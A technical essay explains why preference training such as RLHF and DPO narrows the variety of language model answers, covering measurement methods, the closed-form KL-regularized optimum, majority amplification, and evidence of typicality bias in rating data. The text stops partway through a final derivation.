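# Causes of diversity collapse in preference optimization of language models

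## What narrows, and how preference training works

Diversity collapse is a large fall in the variety of answers that a language model gives to the same prompt. Researchers observe it when they compare a base model, which has learned only to predict text, with the assistant that developers make from it by further training. Much of the literature ties the fall to preference optimization, a part of that further training in which the model learns from judgments that one answer is better than another. Many papers call the effect mode collapse, but *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) finds that the term is used loosely for a wide range of phenomena.

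Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the request "Write a metaphor about time" fifty times each and plotted the answers by similarity of meaning. Most fell into a region around "time is a river", with a smaller region around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test on 15 more recent models and had a language model note what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, the next most common comparison, a sculptor, in 18.4 percent, and a weaver in 13.6 percent (one answer could contain several comparisons). Schaeffer and colleagues therefore conclude that there is one dominant image and a long tail of others, rather than two clusters. They do not dispute that the answers are concentrated, and they found rivers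 in 90.2 percent of the answers from 43 models that the original team shared with them.

The significance of these results is less clear. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Neither team had a matching set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the many river metaphors might closely reflect human habit. The counts also describe finished models, so we can't tell from them whether training narrowed the answers. That requires comparing models before and after training, which takes some knowledge of the stages in between.

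### From base model to preference optimization

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens drawn gives π(y|x), the probability of answer y to prompt x. In a base model, these probabilities reflect the text it learned from, so where that text continues in many ways, repeated draws tend to vary too.

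Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to example answers. Formally, SFT minimizes −log π(y\*|x), where x is the prompt and y\* is the example answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) notes that if each prompt has exactly one example and nothing else limits the model, the loss is lowest when the model gives that example probability one. Several different examples for similar prompts can preserve some variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce or increase variety. Answers were less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset.

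Next come comparisons. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r(x, y), to those choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

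The left side is the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂, which depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give an even split, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60 to 40, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 to 5. The gap doesn't show why raters split. If 60 of 100 raters firmly prefer y₁ and the other 40 firmly prefer y₂, the fitted gap is about 0.4. It is also about 0.4 if all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks y₁ six times in ten. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the different kinds of rater who made them.

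Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these scores to change the language model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective also includes a charge, the KL penalty, for moving away from the reference model, which is the version that preference optimization starts from:

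$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. To estimate it, one samples answers from the model in training and averages log(π/π_ref), the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The larger β is, the more strongly the KL penalty keeps the model, and with it the variety of its answers, close to the reference.

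Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so a large β in their paper means a weak KL penalty. Raheja and Pochhi attribute mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties in their introduction, but in a theorem later in the same survey, collapse occurs when there is no penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that the optimum of the RLHF objective has a closed form, from which one can express the reward through the model's own probabilities. Substituting that into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each pair, with y_w the answer that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected:

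$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The DPO loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. It can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops further. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO has the model generate new answers during training. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, which they think is why it overfits more easily.

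### Measuring variety

A user who reads one answer at a time will seldom notice a collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the essayist Gwern's website, points out that the default answer often improves, while the loss of diversity shows only across many outputs. Measurement therefore starts with many answers to one prompt. Kirk and Mediratta call the variety among these answers per-input diversity, and distinguish it from cross-input diversity, the variety among answers to different prompts. A model that opens every reply with the same phrase would score poorly on cross-input diversity.

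The simplest measures count word sequences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, count the unique sequences of one to five words and divide by the number that a random draw would produce. Such measures ignore meaning. If someone asks whether to tell a friend that her business plan is bad, "Be honest, but kind", "Tell her the truth gently" and "Share your doubts with compassion" all give the same advice with no word in common. "Tell her today" and "Never tell her" share two words out of three but give opposite advice. In story writing with Olmo 3, a family of open models, Karouzos and colleagues found that wording became more varied while meaning became less varied. Between the base model and the final reasoning model, the word-sequence score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

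That second figure measures semantic diversity. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings lie close together, and the score is the average distance between pairs. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers (the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues), so sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen wholly unrelated ones score 16. When answers are labelled, the effective number is simply exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each label's share. For the time metaphors, Schaeffer and colleagues got 6.23 when they counted every metaphor that appeared, but only 1.86 among the 617 answers that committed to a single one. Most of the apparent variety came from a few models that listed several metaphors.

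Embedding similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers. But random pairs mostly answer different prompts, and a shared topic raises similarity by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that addressed the same prompt but expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, though less than the comparison with random pairs suggested.

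Coverage, which doesn't use embeddings, is the share of known valid answers that appear at least once in a model's output. Measuring it requires a list of those answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on a set of simple questions, Llama 8B's coverage was 6 percent when it gave one answer, 48 percent with up to ten and about 97 percent with up to a thousand. Two models' coverage is comparable only when both give the same number of answers.

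Another measure of diversity is contradiction between answers. A classifier labels pairs of answers by whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. This comes closest to measuring whether a model takes different positions, but the score cannot distinguish a range of views from inconsistency, a limit that Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

Any of these scores can drop harmlessly because a model makes fewer mistakes. If asked for 12 × 12 sixteen times, a weak model may answer 144 nine times and give seven different wrong numbers, while a better model answers 144 every time. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute semantic diversity twice, over all sixteen answers and then over only the correct ones. A drop among the correct answers is real narrowing, and its share of the total loss ranged from under 10 percent on one programming test to 83 percent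 on a test of following instructions. For the same reason, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish "default collapse", in which a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt specifies none, from "steerability loss", a decline in its ability to adopt another perspective when instructed. A model can have the first problem without the second, as in their example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

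### Questions with no agreed answer

Moral variety is the range of moral judgments, and of values given as reasons for them, that a model expresses on a contested question. Most of the safeguards above fail here because no checker can remove wrong answers before the count, and nobody has an uncontested list for computing coverage. Karouzos and colleagues concede that their measures detect narrowing but don't identify which perspectives have gone; a model could keep a high score even after dropping a viewpoint entirely.

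It is also unclear which target a model's diversity should be compared with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines mode collapse as higher average similarity than the target's. This works when the target is a known body of text. On a moral question, the target might be the division of opinion among raters or in some wider population, and the two may differ. Researchers usually use the base model's spread because it is available. That does not make the spread morally right, so a departure from it is not in itself a fault.

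An invented case makes the problem easier to handle. A hospital nurse learns that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose. The patient came to no harm and nobody else knows. What should the nurse do? Suppose a base model gives four defensible answers with these probabilities:

| Answer | Main reason | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A. Report the error to a supervisor | Safety of future patients | 40% |
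| B. Give the colleague a day to report it herself | Fairness to the colleague | 30% |
| C. Raise the problem at a staff meeting, naming no one | Prevention without blame | 20% |
| D. Keep it private and help the colleague avoid a repeat | Loyalty | 10% |

The base model's effective number of answers is 3.6. If training shifted the probabilities to 90, 6, 3 and 1 percent, it would fall to 1.5, although all four answers would remain possible. The chance that ten draws all miss answer D would rise from about 35 percent to about 90 percent. With the base model as reference, the KL penalty is smaller for collapse onto the answer that was already the most common. The divergence from the base model is 0.92 for a model that always gives A and 2.30 for one that always gives D.

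### The Janus post and its correction

The term "mode collapse" entered discussion of language models largely through a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The pseudonymous researcher Janus borrowed the term from earlier work on generative adversarial networks to describe differences between two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that there is no one answer, often with more than 99 percent probability on a single token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci gave fairly even probabilities with a slight lean towards 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not help much. The answers barely changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 they became nonsense before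 they became varied.

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Commenters there pointed to OpenAI's description of the method it had used, FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and that some RLHF models gave more varied output than base models.

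Preferences could still have played a part, because labellers' ratings determined which outputs FeedME used for fine-tuning. One commenter reported that Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had said those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, few if any of them base models. If the mix included RLHF models, fine-tuning may have passed on narrowness that RLHF had produced. OpenAI did not publish enough to establish whether this happened.

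Diversity collapse may have causes at several points in the pipeline. Raters may favour familiar, predictable text when two answers are otherwise equally good (typicality bias), so even a reward model with no estimation error would favour conventional answers. The training objective may turn small differences in reward into near-certainty, so that the model expresses only the view a modest majority of raters prefer. Over-optimization may push the model towards a narrow style that an imperfect reward model overrates. The narrowing may also begin before preference optimization, when SFT trains the model to imitate answers from too few sources.

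## What the training objective asks for

RLHF could make a model's answers less varied even if the raters were careful and the reward model reproduced their choices perfectly, because the distribution of answers that maximizes its objective can be much less varied than the starting model's. One can calculate this optimal distribution for a single prompt by assuming that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training maximizes the objective exactly.

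Leaving x out of the notation, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The two sides are equal because r(y) is β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The products π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't generally sum to one, so divide them by their sum, Z:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

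The objective then becomes −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log Z. Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. The divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the optimum. An answer's probability under π\* is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces this formula to reinforcement learning papers from 2010 onwards. DPO is derived from the same formula, so what follows applies to its optimum too.

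Comparing two answers removes Z and makes the formula easier to read:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

The left side, the log-odds of the two answers after training, equals the log-odds before training plus the reward difference divided by β. If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the log-odds stay at the reference model's value for any β. In the nurse example, a reward model that scored all four answers equally would leave the base model's probabilities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

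Now suppose that raters choose answer A, which is to report the error to a supervisor, over each alternative 55 times in 100. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the gap adds 2 to A's log-odds against each other answer, multiplying the odds by about 7.4. A's probability rises from 40 to 83 percent, and the effective number of answers falls from 3.6 to 1.9. With β = 0.05, A's probability rises to 97 percent.

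GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more extreme case. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two initially equally likely answers makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, however, since doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. Bradley-Terry rewards have a natural scale because a difference in reward is the log-odds of the raters' choices, but the scale of verifiable rewards, commonly 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, is arbitrary.

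With verifiable rewards, the optimum leaves the ratios between equally correct answers unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30 percent of the time and by a rare, equally correct method 0.1 percent of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. At the optimum with β = 0.1, wrong answers almost disappear, the common method rises to 99.7 percent and the rare one to 0.3 percent. *SAGE* (2026) describes such rare correct answers as systematically neglected. In this example, the rare method's share triples, but the common method remains 300 times as likely.

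Equal rewards preserve any imbalance in the reference model's probabilities for the correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because they call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. If diversity collapse instead means a fall in variety from the reference model, equal rewards do not cause it among the correct answers.

### From a modest majority to near-certainty

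Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply the formula to raters who disagree. Let a share p of raters prefer y₁ to y₂. A reward model that fits their choices exactly has a gap of log(p/(1−p)) between the two answers. Putting that gap into the log-odds formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

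Suppose the reference model is uniform, meaning it gives both answers the same probability, and raters split 60/40, or 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the optimal model also splits 60/40. With β = 0.1, the optimum shows majority amplification. The odds are raised to the tenth power, which makes them about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. The table shows the majority answer's share at the optimum for several splits, also with a uniform reference.

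| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the two right-hand columns are the realistic ones. If the model matched the raters, a user who asked ten times would have less than a 1 percent chance of never seeing the view favored by 40 percent of them. At 98/2, that chance is about 84 percent.

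The same paper extends the result to wording, predicting that if a person barely cares which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the optimal policy will use one of them nearly all the time. The table suggests that this is too strong for the upper end of the paper's own β range. At β = 0.1, a 51/49 lean becomes only 60/40, and an exact tie doesn't move at all. The prediction does hold at β = 0.01, or when the lean is larger. Raters who consistently prefer familiar wording would produce such a lean, but whether they do has to be tested on preference data.

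Amplification is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, disagree with each other 37 percent of the time, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If one answer is better and 40 percent of the ratings are mistakes, sharpening 60/40 to 98/2 works like a majority vote and recovers the better answer. But if the 40 percent reflect a considered view, such as that the nurse owes her colleague a chance to come forward, the same sharpening nearly removes that view. The reward gap doesn't depend on why raters disagree, so no choice of β could treat the two cases differently.

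### The pull of the reference model

So far the reference model has been neutral between the two answers, but real reference models seldom are. Suppose that the reference model gives y₁ 80 percent of the time and y₂ 20 percent, and that β is 1, so that no amplification occurs. If raters split evenly, the trained model still answers 80/20. If 60 percent of raters prefer y₁, the odds of y₁ are 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the model gives y₁ 86 percent of the time, more often than either the raters or the reference model would. If 60 percent prefer y₂ instead, the odds of y₁ fall to 4/1.5, and the model still gives y₁ 73 percent of the time, even though only a minority of raters prefer it.

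Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this mismatch between the trained model and the reward model "algorithmic bias". The bias disappears only if β is 1 and the reference model is uniform over all valid answers, which they consider practically impossible for a language model. A better reward model wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes one that represents the raters' preferences perfectly. In their view, stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target is itself biased.

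In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one of the two answers a probability close to zero. At β = 1, no finite reward can then change the result much, so the raters' preferences hardly matter. To see how common this is, Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B generate pairs of answers to the same prompt and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference model's relative preference was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length explains much of this, because a text's probability shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer.

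The comparison is weak evidence about whether a point of view survives. A model can word the advice to report an error to a supervisor in thousands of ways, and any particular long version is extremely improbable. Two texts that give the same advice may differ in probability by a factor of a million. Measuring moral variety requires adding up the probabilities of all the texts that take a position, which Xiao and colleagues didn't do.

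Calling the reference model's influence a "bias" also assumes that the goal is to match the raters' preferences. If the goal is to keep the base model's spread of answers, that influence helps preserve it. In the example where raters prefer y₂, their preference ran against the reference model's and made the answers more varied, with a 73/27 split compared with the reference model's 80/20. The optimum narrows most when raters prefer the answers that the reference model already makes more likely.

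β determines which influence dominates. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers become equally probable when β equals the reward gap divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference model. In the nurse example, answer A is four times as probable as D (keeping the matter private) under the base model. If 60 percent of raters preferred D, the two answers would be equally probable at β ≈ 0.29. D would be more probable than A only below that value, and at β = 0.1 it would be about 14 times as probable. Lowering β therefore reduces the reference model's influence but amplifies the majority preference.

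### Reversing the KL penalty

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL and averages over answers from the trained model. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over answers from the reference model, so it grows very large if the trained model almost stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual account, in which reverse KL is "mode seeking". It penalizes the trained model only where that model places probability, so the model can concentrate on one peak of a distribution (a mode) and ignore the others. Forward KL makes the model cover all of them. On this account, developers could keep answers varied by switching to forward KL.

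GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the account is misleading here because it comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two separate peaks, so minimizing reverse KL centers it on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. If a distribution is flexible enough to match the target exactly, minimizing either divergence gives the same result, because both are zero at the target. GX-Chen and colleagues demonstrate this with a distribution that can assign any probability to each of its options, and a large language model is closer to that case than to a bell curve. The variety of the result then depends on the target, which is π\* under the RLHF objective. If π\* puts 98 percent on one answer, a model that matches it perfectly does the same.

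Using forward KL as the penalty gives a different target, which one can derive in a few lines. The part of the objective that depends on π is Σ π(y)r(y) + β Σ π_ref(y) log π(y). Maximizing it while keeping the probabilities' sum at one requires r(y) + βπ_ref(y)/π(y) to equal the same constant, Λ, for every answer. Rearranged, that is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},\qquad \Lambda>\max_y r(y)$$

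where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. (This form assumes that the reference model gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward.) Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so once again their ratio stays where the reference model had it. When rewards differ and β shrinks, Λ has to move down towards the highest reward to keep the sum at one, and the best answer's share approaches 100 percent. Forward KL therefore has neither of the properties that would cure the problem: it doesn't even out a lopsided reference model, and it doesn't stop a weak penalty from concentrating the answers.

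Forward KL reduces the concentration considerably. With raters split 60/40 and a uniform reference, its optimum is about 89/11 at β = 0.1, compared with 98/2 for reverse KL. At β = 0.01, forward KL still gives the minority's answer a probability of about 1.2 percent, while reverse KL gives it less than one part in 10¹⁷. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and only secondarily on the type of KL. That seems right about whether answers concentrate. But the type of KL still matters substantially to someone who draws a hundred answers at β = 0.01, who would see the minority's answer about once on average under forward KL and almost certainly never under reverse KL.

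Training runs also suggest that the direction of the KL penalty has some effect. In mathematics training with a small Qwen3 model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices more random than is useful for maths. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both divergences while raising β in a run with the ordinary reverse penalty. Reverse KL fell sharply and forward KL much more slowly, which indicates that some of the reference model's answers had become very rare and remained so. *ARMOR* attributes this to mode seeking, but a concentrated target would also make those answers rare, so the measurement is consistent with both explanations.

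### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues go beyond what the formula shows and attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. Xiao and colleagues attribute the bias they identify to the same term. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) disagree in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They hold that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that KL regularization only opposes it.

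We can check this by changing β in the 60/40 example with a uniform reference. The optimum is 51/49 at β = 10, 60/40 at β = 1, and 98/2 at β = 0.1. With no penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, and Xiao and colleagues prove that this happens even if the majority is only 51 percent. Strengthening the KL penalty always brings the optimum closer to the reference model. Sinha and colleagues are right about what pushes the model away from the variety it started with.

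The case against KL has a narrower valid version, which becomes visible when one splits the penalty into two parts, as Slocum and colleagues do:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

H(π) is the entropy, which is higher when answers are more varied. The other part rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability, and on its own it would favour the single most probable one. Both parts are multiplied by the same β, so a developer can't increase the weight on variety without also increasing the weight on the reference model's probabilities. This explains the algorithmic bias but not majority amplification, which appears in full even when the reference is uniform. In that case the second part is constant, and the KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus that is too small relative to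 the rewards. Slocum and colleagues propose separate coefficients for the two parts, which is a sensible fix, but it doesn't follow that the KL penalty causes the amplification.

Some defenders of KL regularization also overstate its benefits. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. The paper proves that its regularized optimum gives every answer a probability above zero, and presents this as protection against mode collapse. The same result holds for RLHF because the factor exp(r/β) in the closed form is positive for any finite reward, so any answer that the reference model can give keeps some probability, however small.

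But a 98/2 split is consistent with that proof, and so is the 99.9999 percent majority that an 80/20 split produces at β = 0.1. With that majority, it would take roughly 700,000 draws to have an even chance of seeing the minority's answer once. The proof rules out only a probability of exactly zero, and people who complain that a model always gives the same answer don't mean that the other answers have exactly zero probability.

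### What training reaches

All of these results describe the exact optimum, but real training ends elsewhere, sometimes short of it. Training starts at the reference model and moves away in small steps, so a brief run may end well before the optimum. If raters split 60/40 and β = 0.01, the optimum is about 40 units of log-odds from an even split. A run that covered only 2 of those units would leave the model splitting its answers 88/12. Models can therefore be much more varied than the formula implies, especially when β is very small.

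Trained models can be less varied than the objective's optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. Because the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet across several random seeds and values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred. The optimum can't account for the runs that settled on 2, because with equal rewards it never makes the base model's less likely answer the more likely one.

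Sinha and colleagues offer a mechanism for this kind of excess. They analyse an idealized training process that moves in infinitely small steps and maximizes reward alone, over a fixed list of outcomes. If pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the model's current average reward, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Each advantage is multiplied by p because the model learns about an outcome only when it samples it, and it samples probable outcomes more often. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 50 and 30 percent and a reward of 1 each, and a bad answer has a probability of 20 percent and a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side for the two good answers is 0.10 − 0.06, which is positive. The more common answer therefore gains probability relative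 to the other, although it is no better, and its higher probability then speeds up its further gains.

The paper's claim that the argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards needs a qualification. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. The loop needs at least one worse answer, and it slows as that answer becomes rare. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which adds a component to the gradient that pulls the ratios back. The full gradient is then zero at only one distribution that gives every answer some probability, π\*. When β is small, the pull is weak, and random variation in which answers the model samples could easily overcome it. This may have happened in the runs with 1s and 2s.

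Sinha and colleagues also built a grid on which 35 paths lead to one outcome and 7 to another, and both outcomes earn the same reward. They trained a policy on it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, and added a bonus for entropy. If all 42 paths were equally likely, the first outcome would occur 83 percent of the time, but in training it reached nearly 100 percent. The policy had found both outcomes early on, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the result.

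An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attributes the collapse to how PPO calculates advantages. In its example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely. PPO compares each reward with a running estimate of the model's usual reward. In this example, the estimate starts at zero and is set to the latest reward after every attempt.

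The model samples "wedding", the reward exceeds the estimate by 1, and the word's probability rises to 73 percent. It then samples "party", the reward is 0.5 below the new estimate, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82 percent. When the model samples "party" again, the reward equals the lowered estimate and the probabilities stay the same. The next "wedding" earns more than the estimate, and its probability rises to 88 percent. This cycle can continue forever, so a fixed difference in reward can produce an unlimited number of updates in favour of one word.

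A commenter objected that the problem is the estimate, which swings back and forth only because the example uses a constant learning rate. The post concedes that a decaying rate would probably stop the endless updates. But "party" would disappear even with a perfectly accurate estimate, because without a KL penalty the optimum is to say "wedding" every time. With a penalty, the log-odds would stop at 0.5/β, which at β = 0.1 still means 99.3 percent "wedding". The post's proposed alternative calculation settles at 62/38 in this example, exactly the closed-form optimum for β = 1 and a uniform reference. The example thus shows a way for collapse to happen that doesn't depend on the size of the reward difference, but the final policy is the same one that unpenalized reward maximization already produces.

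The post's main author wrote the analysis believing that RLHF was responsible for mode collapse in language models. In a footnote, he says he still considers the theory correct under its assumptions, but that empirical evidence has since persuaded him that RLHF is less responsible than he had thought.

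## Evidence from preference data

When two answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps them in the ratio that the reference model gave them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that such ties are rarer than they should be, because of typicality bias: raters who find two answers equally useful still tend to pick the more familiar one. With the prompt left out of the notation, their model of the reward is

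$$r(y)=u(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\epsilon$$

Here u(y) is the real usefulness of answer y. The second term uses a base model's log-probability as a proxy for how typical the text is, and α is the strength of raters' bias toward typical text. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* gives this bias "a central role in mode collapse".

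The hypothesis comes from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated contact (the mere-exposure effect) and to judge statements that are easy to take in as truer and better (processing fluency). These findings give a reason to expect a positive α, but they don't establish its size. The studies that Zhang and colleagues cite did not involve people grading chatbot answers. Mere exposure depends on what a particular person has met before, whereas a base model's probabilities summarize a huge collection of text that no rater has read. Raters may also be instructed to reward accuracy or originality. The bias could well be strong for product descriptions and weak for jokes.

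### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual answers for qualities including correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models. They then used logistic regression to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating from the difference between the two answers' averages, and took the coefficient as the estimate of α. They repeated the regression on all 28,283 pairs, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

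| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

The odds ratios are easier to interpret. In the first row, one standard deviation is a difference of about 0.6 in average log-probability, which makes each token about 1.8 times as probable on average. An answer more typical than its rival by that much had a 59 percent chance of receiving the higher helpfulness rating. The odds ratios are larger in the full set because differences in typicality are about twice as spread out there. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect in the full set as slightly smaller, but only α is smaller.

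The paper's appendix extends the check to four more datasets and five smaller base models, with 2,500 pairs from each dataset. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so Zhang and colleagues counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The rate was 54 to 62 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

This is much weaker evidence than the HelpSteer regression. Base models learn from a lot of accurate, well-written text, so better answers are often more probable, and even unbiased raters would then choose the more probable answer more than 50 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues interpret the higher rates for larger base models as a stronger bias, but larger models may just be better at assigning high probability to good answers. Not all the raters were human, either. GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset, and the Skywork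 dataset mixes sources.

### From a biased reward to a sharper model

Putting the biased reward into the closed-form optimum gives

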